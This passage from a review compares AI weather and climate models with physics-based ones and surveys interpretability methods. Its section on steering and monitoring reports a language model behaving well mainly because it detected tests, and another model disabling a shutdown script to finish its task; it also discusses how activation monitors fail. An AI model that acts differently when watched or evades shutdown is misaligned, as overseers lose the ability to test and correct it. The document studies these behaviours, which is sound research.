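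Sun and colleagues prepared five training sets. The first was complete. For the second, they removed every state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly means every cyclone of Category 3 to 5. This removed a quarter of the data, so for the third they removed the same amount at random but kept the strong storms. One of the last two sets left out strong storms only in the western Pacific, and the other only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each set and tested all 25 on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

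The networks with strong storms in their training data forecast the 20 test storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms, the pressure fell until it approached 988 hectopascals, then fell much more slowly and barely passed 980, while the real storms went below 970. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the training data, these networks weakened it. For Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour in a day in 2023, all their forecasts predicted a moderate storm, and nothing in the output indicated an error.

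The usual scores did not reveal the problem either, because these networks were as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

The training data still included deep low-pressure systems from outside the tropics, but these didn't help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. Temperature contrasts drive those storms, whereas heat from condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without any from the western Pacific still forecast that the test storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Training on physically similar events from elsewhere can therefore help a network forecast an event that is new to a region.

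Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they tested only one early model and one kind of extreme.

### Record-breaking heat

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested already trained models instead of retraining one. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land.

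Across all days, GraphCast and FuXi, a similar AI model, forecast temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. But HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The AI models underestimated how hot the heat records were and how cold the cold records were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the forecasts have a soft ceiling near the most extreme values in the training data.

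The models they tested are an "older generation", the researcher Leonardo Olivetti told Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, also object to the comparison. Scoring only the days on which a record was broken favours HRES, even if it has no better information. A network that minimises squared error forecasts an average, as with GraphCast's blurred storms. If 36°C and 42°C are equally likely, it forecasts 39°C, and so never predicts that a record of 40°C will be broken. HRES is a single simulation, which would give something like 36°C or 42°C, so it would sometimes predict the record.

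Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, sets of forecasts whose spread expresses the uncertainty. The AI ensembles came from two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2. The results are for forecasts, up to five days ahead, of heat records over land in 2022.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Typical error of the ensemble average on records |
|---|---|---|
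| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1°C |
| The same, with a standard statistical correction | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9°C |

The second row shows that much of the physics-based ensemble's poor performance came from biased near-ground temperatures and too narrow a spread, both of which could be corrected. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and the AI models still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

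The results also depend on the reference data. ERA5 has 622,799 records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The AI models came out clearly ahead when scored against the operational analysis or 5,778 weather stations, but not consistently when scored against ERA5.

This doesn't fully overturn the earlier result. Zhang and colleagues had also shifted all the forecasts up and down by varying amounts, which should partly make up for averaging, and HRES still distinguished record days better than GraphCast did. According to *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026), Zhang's team is now testing the newer ensembles and suspects they have similar limits. For now, the best evidence is that the newer AI ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

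That is compatible with what Sun and colleagues found. A record temperature in London would be unremarkable in Seville, so a network may have learned what it needs for London from hotter places. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out a failure to extrapolate.

Results for cyclones are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the positions of about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble did. But FGN's strongest winds were too weak, while the ensemble's were within 10 per cent of the reference on average. ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds, and FGN's winds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on better data, so FGN may have learned from ERA5 a limit on how strong cyclone winds can be.

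### Experiments with a known answer

All these tests need extreme events that have already happened. Researchers can also invent a disturbance, feed it to the network and compare the response with what physics predicts. This works without looking inside the network, but only if researchers know what the correct response is.

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Huawei's Pangu-Weather by starting it from long-term average weather, which never occurs on any actual day, and adding one disturbance at a time. In one experiment they kept heating a patch of the tropical atmosphere. Simplified equations from the 1960s and 1980s predict that winds along the equator will then blow towards the heating from both sides, and that a pair of rotating circulations will form to its west. Pangu-Weather produced this pattern, along with large waves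 that spread towards the poles. In other experiments, small local disturbances grew into realistic hurricanes and mid-latitude storms, and winds that were out of balance with the pressure adjusted until they matched it.

A network that could only reproduce past weather would probably have failed these tests, because the starting states were unlike anything in the training data. Scientists can therefore use their existing short theories of the atmosphere to test a network, even when they have no short theory of the network itself.

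Other researchers have since applied the method to individual storms. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) used FuXi to find the small changes around a cyclone that would alter its path the most. The changes developed in much the same way in WRF, a physics-based model. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) adjusted the starting weather for Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the forecast storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Planners could use such storms to prepare for events that haven't happened yet, but no observation can confirm that this storm is possible.

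A model that passes these tests may still have a limit on how strong an event it can predict. The test disturbances had unfamiliar shapes but weren't extremely strong, and Sun and colleagues' networks failed on extremely strong events.

### Warmer seas and more carbon dioxide

AI weather models keep much of their skill when they start from a warmer climate. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) tested three of them, including GraphCast, starting from a simulated mid-century climate about 1.5°C warmer than 2023. Their short forecasts were still good, but over land they drifted back towards the cooler climate of the training data. According to *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025), AI models already have this kind of cold bias when forecasting today's weather.

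A small drift over a few days could become a large error over decades. The clearest experiments on this problem use ACE2, an AI climate model with 450 million parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Given the observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide, it reproduces 80 years of global temperature trends. But its developers, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), warned in *ACE2* that its responses to each one alone were not entirely realistic.

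A simple formula shows why a good fit to the past can't settle this. Let the air warm by $T = aS + bC$, where $S$ is the warming of the sea and $C$ the rise in carbon dioxide. If the two always rose together in the training data, so that $S = kC$, then

$$T = (ak + b)\,C$$

Training can determine only the sum $ak + b$. A network that puts all the weight on the sea and one that puts it all on carbon dioxide fit the past equally well. More data of the same kind won't distinguish them, so researchers have to vary one input while holding the other constant.

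In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments on two earlier versions of ACE2 and a new one. All three imitate SHiELD, a physics-based model, so SHiELD's results were treated as the correct answer.

| Experiment | Earlier version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Observed sea temperatures, carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level | Air warms by only about 0.3°C from 1980 to 2020 | Matches SHiELD |
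| Sea 4°C warmer, carbon dioxide unchanged | Land cools | Typical error of 0.22°C |
| Carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples, with a simple ocean that can respond | Lower atmosphere completes its warming in about 90 days | Matches SHiELD's gradual warming |

Clark and colleagues fixed this by adding SHiELD simulations to the training data in which the sea warmed by 1°C a year while carbon dioxide jumped to a random level every 30 days. The new version needed about a quarter less data than the earlier ones. But such simulations can come only from a physics-based model, because sea temperature and carbon dioxide have never varied independently in the real world.

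Leaving carbon dioxide out altogether can make a model warm too slowly. This happened to a version of ACE2 in the comparison by Henn and colleagues, where the models had to infer the warming from the sea. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, hid up to 20 randomly chosen input variables at each training step so that the network couldn't rely on any one of them. For 2015 to 2024, years outside its training data, this reduced the shortfall in the warming trend from 0.28 to 0.18°C per decade. The remaining shortfall is still serious, since it would add up to 1.8°C over a century.

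Past climates offer another check, as the last ice age did for CESM2. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested a network that imitates CESM2's ocean, using a simulation of the climate about 6,000 years ago. The network reproduced changes in the ocean's variability as well as in its average state. The test was deliberately mild, with conditions that stayed within the range of the training data.

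### Keeping the known equations

Instead of testing whether a network has learned the laws of physics, engineers can write the laws in. NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues published in 2024, calculates the large-scale motion of the air with the usual equations and leaves the rest to a network:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial t} = R(x) + N_\theta(x)$$

As before, $R$ is the resolved motion, and the network $N_\theta$ replaces the parameterisations. Its parameters $\theta$ come from training on ERA5.

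This gives a reason besides the model's record to trust part of it, because the equations of motion also hold in a warmer climate and $R$ needs no examples from one. But the network still handles clouds, which are the main reason physics-based models disagree about future warming. In the comparison by Henn and colleagues, NeuralGCM captured most of the observed warming without carbon dioxide as an input, as Yermakov and colleagues note. Two models without built-in equations of motion, ArchesWeatherGen and DLESyM, did too, so the equations may not be the reason. Sun and colleagues add that we shouldn't assume a hybrid can forecast unseen storms without testing it.

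Engineers can also use a conventional scheme to calculate how carbon dioxide affects radiation through clear skies, as Mahesh and colleagues did in a version of ACE described by Clark and colleagues. With fixed sea temperatures, this version predicted the right immediate changes in rainfall and evaporation. Nobody has shown that it works in long simulations with an ocean that responds, and it leaves out the rapid response of clouds.

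A lighter approach is to let a network make its prediction and then correct the result so that it obeys a conservation law. The law constrains a total, though, and the network can still get the parts wrong. ACE2 conserves water by adjusting the rainfall:

$$P = E - \frac{\Delta W}{\Delta t}$$

where $P$ is rainfall, $E$ is evaporation and $\Delta W/\Delta t$ is the rate at which water vapour builds up in the air. Suppose evaporation is 3 millimetres a day, and the network wrongly predicts that vapour is building up at 0.9 millimetres a day. The correction then cuts the rain to 2.1, which balances the budget perfectly and is wrong. Something like this happened when Clark and colleagues quadrupled the carbon dioxide in an earlier version. Rainfall fell by almost 1 millimetre a day, about ten times too much, mainly because of the correction.

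Requiring the network to conserve energy helped only a little. It slowed the premature warming in versions trained without the new data, but not enough to match SHiELD. Versions trained with the new data roughly conserved energy even without the constraint.

Enforcing the balance between wind and pressure in a cyclone might not make a network predict the storm's strength correctly, because a weak cyclone can satisfy the balance as well as a strong one. Sun and colleagues found that the balance failed near the centre of FourCastNet's storms, but about equally whether or not the training data included strong storms. GraphCast's storms passed a similar check when MacMillan and Ouellette altered their strength.

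### Failures that tests can miss

Testing a model's behaviour can replace a theory of how it works only where the right answer is known. For a climate with much more carbon dioxide, that answer usually comes from a physics-based model, so passing the test shows only that the network agrees with that model. A network that perfectly imitated CESM2 before its treatment of clouds was corrected would have passed every comparison with CESM2 and reproduced its excessive sensitivity. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls a good match to the historical record necessary but insufficient, and the same is true of a good match to another model.

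Researchers also have to think of what to test, and they can get surprisingly far without looking inside the network. Anyone who knew that sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together in ACE2's training data could have predicted that the model might fail to separate their effects. Knowing the training data is much easier than knowing how the network works, and it led Clark and colleagues to both the right experiments and the remedy.

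A ceiling on storm strength is harder to find this way. Sun and colleagues could find one because they had data on real storms stronger than any in the altered training data. The same test is impossible for a storm stronger than any on record, because nobody has observed its starting state or outcome. Someone who understood how the network calculates a storm's strength could check whether the calculation levels off, and where. This would show when to stop trusting the forecast, but not how strong the real storm would become. A readable formula can be checked in the same way, but it may still be inaccurate. The equation for updrafts also failed in a climate colder than those used to fit it.

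Some faults appear so rarely that even long tests can miss them. Clark and colleagues ran their new model for 1,000 simulated years in each of four climates. Three runs were stable, but in the fourth, the winds in the stratosphere fluctuated in year 506, almost all the water vapour there disappeared within a year, and the air near the ground then warmed by 1.6°C in about eight years, with no change in carbon dioxide to cause it. A 500-year test would have missed the fault. Further experiments suggested that neither the new training data nor the energy constraint was the main cause, which is still unknown. Until it is found, a smooth 1,000-year run of a retrained model can't establish whether the fault is gone or would appear in a longer run.

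## What can a partial explanation achieve?

Researchers could fix the fault that appeared in year 506 of Clark and colleagues' simulation without a theory of the whole network, but they would need to know how the network calculates water vapour in the stratosphere and why that calculation occasionally goes wrong. Some other uses require a much less complete explanation, and some a more complete one.

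| Use of an explanation | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Very little, because other evidence will test it |
| Finding a bug | One step of the computation that fails on some inputs |
| Choosing what to retrain | Which part limits the network in new conditions |
| Steering an output | One internal quantity that changes the output without serious side effects |
| Monitoring | A signal that appears whenever the behaviour does, even in unfamiliar cases |
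| Guaranteeing behaviour | Everything that could affect the behaviour |

The order is approximate because how much harm a mistake would do also matters. For example, a rough idea of how to steer a network is enough if a failed attempt does no harm.

### A gap in a protein database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids from the rest of the chain. For *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on one such model, ESM-2. Up to 2,548 features in a single layer matched known biological concepts, such as the places where a protein binds to other molecules. At most 46 neurons in a layer matched such concepts, partly because an autoencoder learns far more features than the layer has neurons.

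One feature was active on the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was also active in a protein whose database entry didn't mention the pattern. This was a small discovery, since a second database had already recorded the pattern in that protein. Features that mark patterns in unrelated protein families and match no existing label are better candidates for new biology.

Simon and Zou didn't need to know how ESM-2 detects the Nudix box, which is still unexplained. The cloud cover formula was similarly useful because it raised the question of why ice counts for more than liquid, which other evidence helped to answer.

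### A bug in counting brackets

Finding a bug requires some knowledge of the computation itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (all but about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models). They then looked for circuits, which are small sets of neurons and connections that can carry out a task on their own.

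One task was to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. The circuit they found marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens (words or symbols), and $b_i$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. If $d$ is above a threshold, the model closes two brackets.

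An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it shrinks as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make the model close a simple list twice by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. The long-list failure also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability, in which nobody had traced a circuit.

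Much of the network around the circuit remained unexplained. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the summary above leaves out 59 other components with 1,217 more connections. Gao and colleagues think it would have been hard to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### Which layer to retrain

A network that represents small eddies well in one flow often fails in another. Engineers can retrain some of its layers on a little data from the new flow, a method called transfer learning, but they have to choose which layers. The usual advice, which comes from image recognition, is to retrain the deepest layers, those nearest the output, because the early ones learn features that most images share.

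Subel, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling*, found that this advice was wrong for two-dimensional turbulence. Their networks had eleven layers and estimated the effect of eddies too small for a 128 by 128 grid. The researchers trained each network on 2,000 snapshots of one flow, then retrained it on 200 snapshots of another. In one pair of flows, the second had a Reynolds number (a measure of how turbulent a flow is) 100 times higher. In another, the force stirring the second flow acted at much larger scales. In the third pair, the turbulence in the first flow was dying away, while a force kept stirring the second.

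Without retraining, simulations of the new flow had the wrong amount of energy at small scales. Subel and colleagues tried retraining every combination of one, two or three of the nine hidden layers, 129 in all. Retraining the second layer alone worked best for two of the pairs. For the change from dying to stirred turbulence, retraining the second and fifth together worked best, while retraining only the tenth was as bad as not retraining at all. Retraining the right layers on 200 snapshots worked almost as well as training a new network on 2,000.

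They then looked for the reason. Each hidden layer contains 4,096 kernels, which are 5-by-5 grids of weights that the network slides across a map. The 25 numbers in a kernel mean little to a reader, but a Fourier transform, which breaks a map into waves, shows what they do:

$$\widehat{W * g}(k) = \hat W(k)\,\hat g(k)$$

Here $W * g$ is the result of sliding kernel $W$ over map $g$, the hats mark Fourier transforms, and $k$ is the number of waves that fit across the map. A kernel therefore multiplies the strength of each wave by a fixed factor. In one dimension, the weights ¼, ½, ¼ form a low-pass filter, which keeps long waves and removes the shortest ones, while −¼, ½, −¼ form a high-pass filter, which does the reverse.

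Subel and colleagues grouped the kernels by their transforms and found both of these types, along with band-pass filters, which keep a middle range of waves, and Gabor filters, which select waves of a certain length and direction. Retraining substantially changed only a few kernels. In the second layer, it mostly turned nearly inactive kernels into low-pass filters. In the tenth, it produced more complicated filters, some of them high-pass. The correct outputs for the old and new flows differed at large scales, so the network needed new low-pass filters, which only the second layer learned.

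The filters explained the choice of layer, but the 129 trials had already made it. For choosing layers in advance, Subel and colleagues propose a different test, which measures how the loss on data from the new flow changes when a layer's parameters $\theta$ move in two random directions $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$L(\delta_1, \delta_2) = L(\theta + \delta_1 v_1 + \delta_2 v_2)$$

A low, smooth surface suggests that the layer will be easy to retrain. This test correctly identified the early layers as the best to retrain, but only for the same three pairs of flows, where the answer was already known. It has not yet been shown to identify the best layer for a new problem.

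In a follow-up, *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models*, Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) applied the analysis to a simplified ocean with two layers of water. They found the same kinds of filter whether the flow consisted of round eddies or long jets. In an unfamiliar flow, the network's activations were too weak from the early layers onwards, and so was its output. Retraining the network's second layer on 2 or 10 per cent of the usual amount of data largely corrected this. They didn't retrain any other layer for comparison, so the result supports choosing the second layer but doesn't show that it was the best choice.

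We can know that each kernel is a filter without knowing what thousands of them compute together. Subel's networks have more than 900,000 weights in their hidden layers, with a nonlinear step after each layer. Darman and colleagues say it is still unclear why particular filters, or combinations of them, work.

### Steering, monitoring and guarantees

Steering a model can require surprisingly little understanding of it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Anthropic tested its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers didn't want, had unexpectedly dropped to zero because the model had become much better at detecting tests and behaved well in them.

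Researchers at Anthropic compared a model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Their very incomplete understanding of how the model detects tests was enough for this purpose. But the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it may have caused the misaligned behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind doubts this, but says researchers have to check for it. One feature was also enough to strengthen Hurricane Ida in GraphCast, even though the later layers remained unexplained.

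A monitor checks a network's activations and raises an alarm when a certain signal appears. The simplest kind is a probe, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. Google DeepMind found that probes built from a few sparse autoencoder features mostly did no better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar inputs, although it had expected them to because people could interpret them. A detector of personal information did do better, but it lost its advantage on text that was only in English. A monitor that people can interpret can therefore still fail in new conditions, for reasons that are mostly unknown.

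Forecasters might want a monitor that warns when a storm is approaching the maximum strength a network can predict. The monitor would have to work for storms stronger than any on record, for which nobody has test cases. Monitoring therefore requires a better explanation of the network than steering does, because researchers who steer a network can see at once whether its output has changed.

An explanation can support a guarantee about a model's behaviour only if it covers the whole model or the proof assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues proved such guarantees for tiny transformers, but even then small unexplained errors weakened the shortest proofs.

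### Should researchers aim for complete understanding?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, used to aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. It has given this up for what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing a concrete task and using the simplest method that works. One such task is to discover a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

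Part of the team's evidence comes from its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team had measured progress by how accurately a given number of features could reconstruct the activations, but it could not say how much a slightly smaller error mattered. The error also showed no sign of going away, and larger dictionaries of features kept revealing new concepts in what smaller ones had failed to reconstruct. Experiments that delete part of a network can also mislead, because other parts sometimes compensate.

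Simpler methods often did better. In one test, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found, without needing to examine its activations, that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

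A team at Google DeepMind thinks networks have some readable structure, which drives most of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. The team is willing to leave the messy rules unexplained, which would be riskier for a weather model if they included its rules for hurricanes. The team does not rule out complete understanding, and recommends keeping it as one of several research bets.

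*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao, 2025) defends the original aim of full understanding. Gao compares partial methods to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Someone who knows why a method works is also more likely to know when it will stop working. Climate scientists also need to know when a network trained only on the past climate will fail.

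Leo Gao's evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, the best account of one simple language task involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. The weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the new circuits come from models designed to be easy to interpret. He also admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

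One reader replied that no human can keep all the detail of a large network in mind. Even a perfect answer to a single question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. This is a strong objection to complete understanding of the largest models, but it applies much less to a network with a few thousand parameters.

At equal performance, the weight-sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models, and a researcher could work out a circuit in roughly a day. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the leading ones.

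GraphCast is within that range, but a hundredfold increase in computing would mean training it for four weeks on 3,200 chips instead of 32. A cloud cover network with 10,000 parameters would need little computing to train, even at a thousand times the normal amount. These ratios come from language models and may differ for the atmosphere, but they suggest that parameterisations are a good place to try sparse training.

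Anthropic gave up some rigour in its attribution graphs so that they could work on large models. Each graph is a diagram of the features that led to one answer. The features come from transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate what a network's layers compute. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even then, a graph captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Gao and colleagues add that the method doesn't fully explain how attention gives some tokens more weight than others.

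In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found support for some of the claims for sparse models. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text.

| Model | Non-zero weights explained on the original text | Explained reliably on ten sets of new text |
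|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37% | 15% |
| A second sparse model | 21% | 10% |
| An ordinary model with the same design as the second | 13% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in the best model still have no reliable rule. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Sparsity may not help in every kind of network. In image models, Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, found circuits with about 2.5 times fewer connections but no consistent gain in interpretability. But Zhang removed weights from trained models, whereas Gao and colleagues made theirs sparse during training.

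The pragmatic and ambitious camps are closer than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind wants methods to be validated on concrete predictions, and the bracket circuit met that standard when it revealed a failure that ordinary models share. In their November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the two approaches as two of six research directions. They say it is still unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural testing misses.

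### Explanations that only look complete

Barez and colleagues list false confidence among the risks of partial understanding. A circuit can be small, readable and accurate on its task even if it is not the mechanism the network uses. Drori (2026) showed this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* by repeating the weight-sparse experiments with a nonsensical task. After a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to produce "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. No sensible model does this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

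The search can produce such circuits because it chooses which nodes to delete. For almost any desired output, a large network contains some set of nodes that will produce it once the nodes that counteract it are deleted. Drori also found that some nodes responded to different things in the circuit than in the full network.

In another task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The examples always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could choose correctly either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs produced an accurate circuit. Many of these circuits used the second name, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was still right on 81 per cent of such sentences,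 so those circuits misdescribed it.

Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. Drori's experiments also replaced deleted activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with average values, which may give more faithful circuits.

Attribution graphs can also mislead by leaving out intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested transcoders on a toy network whose workings were known, and found that they could turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same answers. Suppose a language model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An explanation in which the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin predicts the same answer as one in which it has learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

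An intervention can distinguish between competing explanations of a model's answer. Anthropic's researchers replaced the model's Texas features with those for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento, which a direct link from Dallas would not explain. Interventions are weaker evidence when they change many parts at once, as the search for circuits does, or when other parts of the network compensate for the change.

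Another useful check is whether the same analysis finds similar structure in an untrained network. Drori cites earlier work in which similar searches found circuits that did well on image tasks inside networks with random weights, and seasonal features also appeared in an untrained copy of GraphCast. This comparison would help with the turbulence filters too. Any 5-by-5 kernel has a smooth Fourier transform with a peak somewhere, so some random kernels would also look like low-pass or high-pass filters. The stronger evidence for the turbulence filters is that retraining turned inactive kernels into low-pass filters where the new flow required them.

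Repeating the analysis shows whether an explanation depends on a random choice. One run of Drori's search might have produced either rule, and a researcher who ran it only once would have had no reason to doubt the result.

Explanations are less likely to pass tests on new cases by accident. In Pythia-70m, the share of weights with an apparently good explanation fell from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required the explanations to work reliably on new text. Gu and Last's correction using GraphCast's convection feature failed a similar test, because it helped only when they chose the setting for each storm in hindsight.
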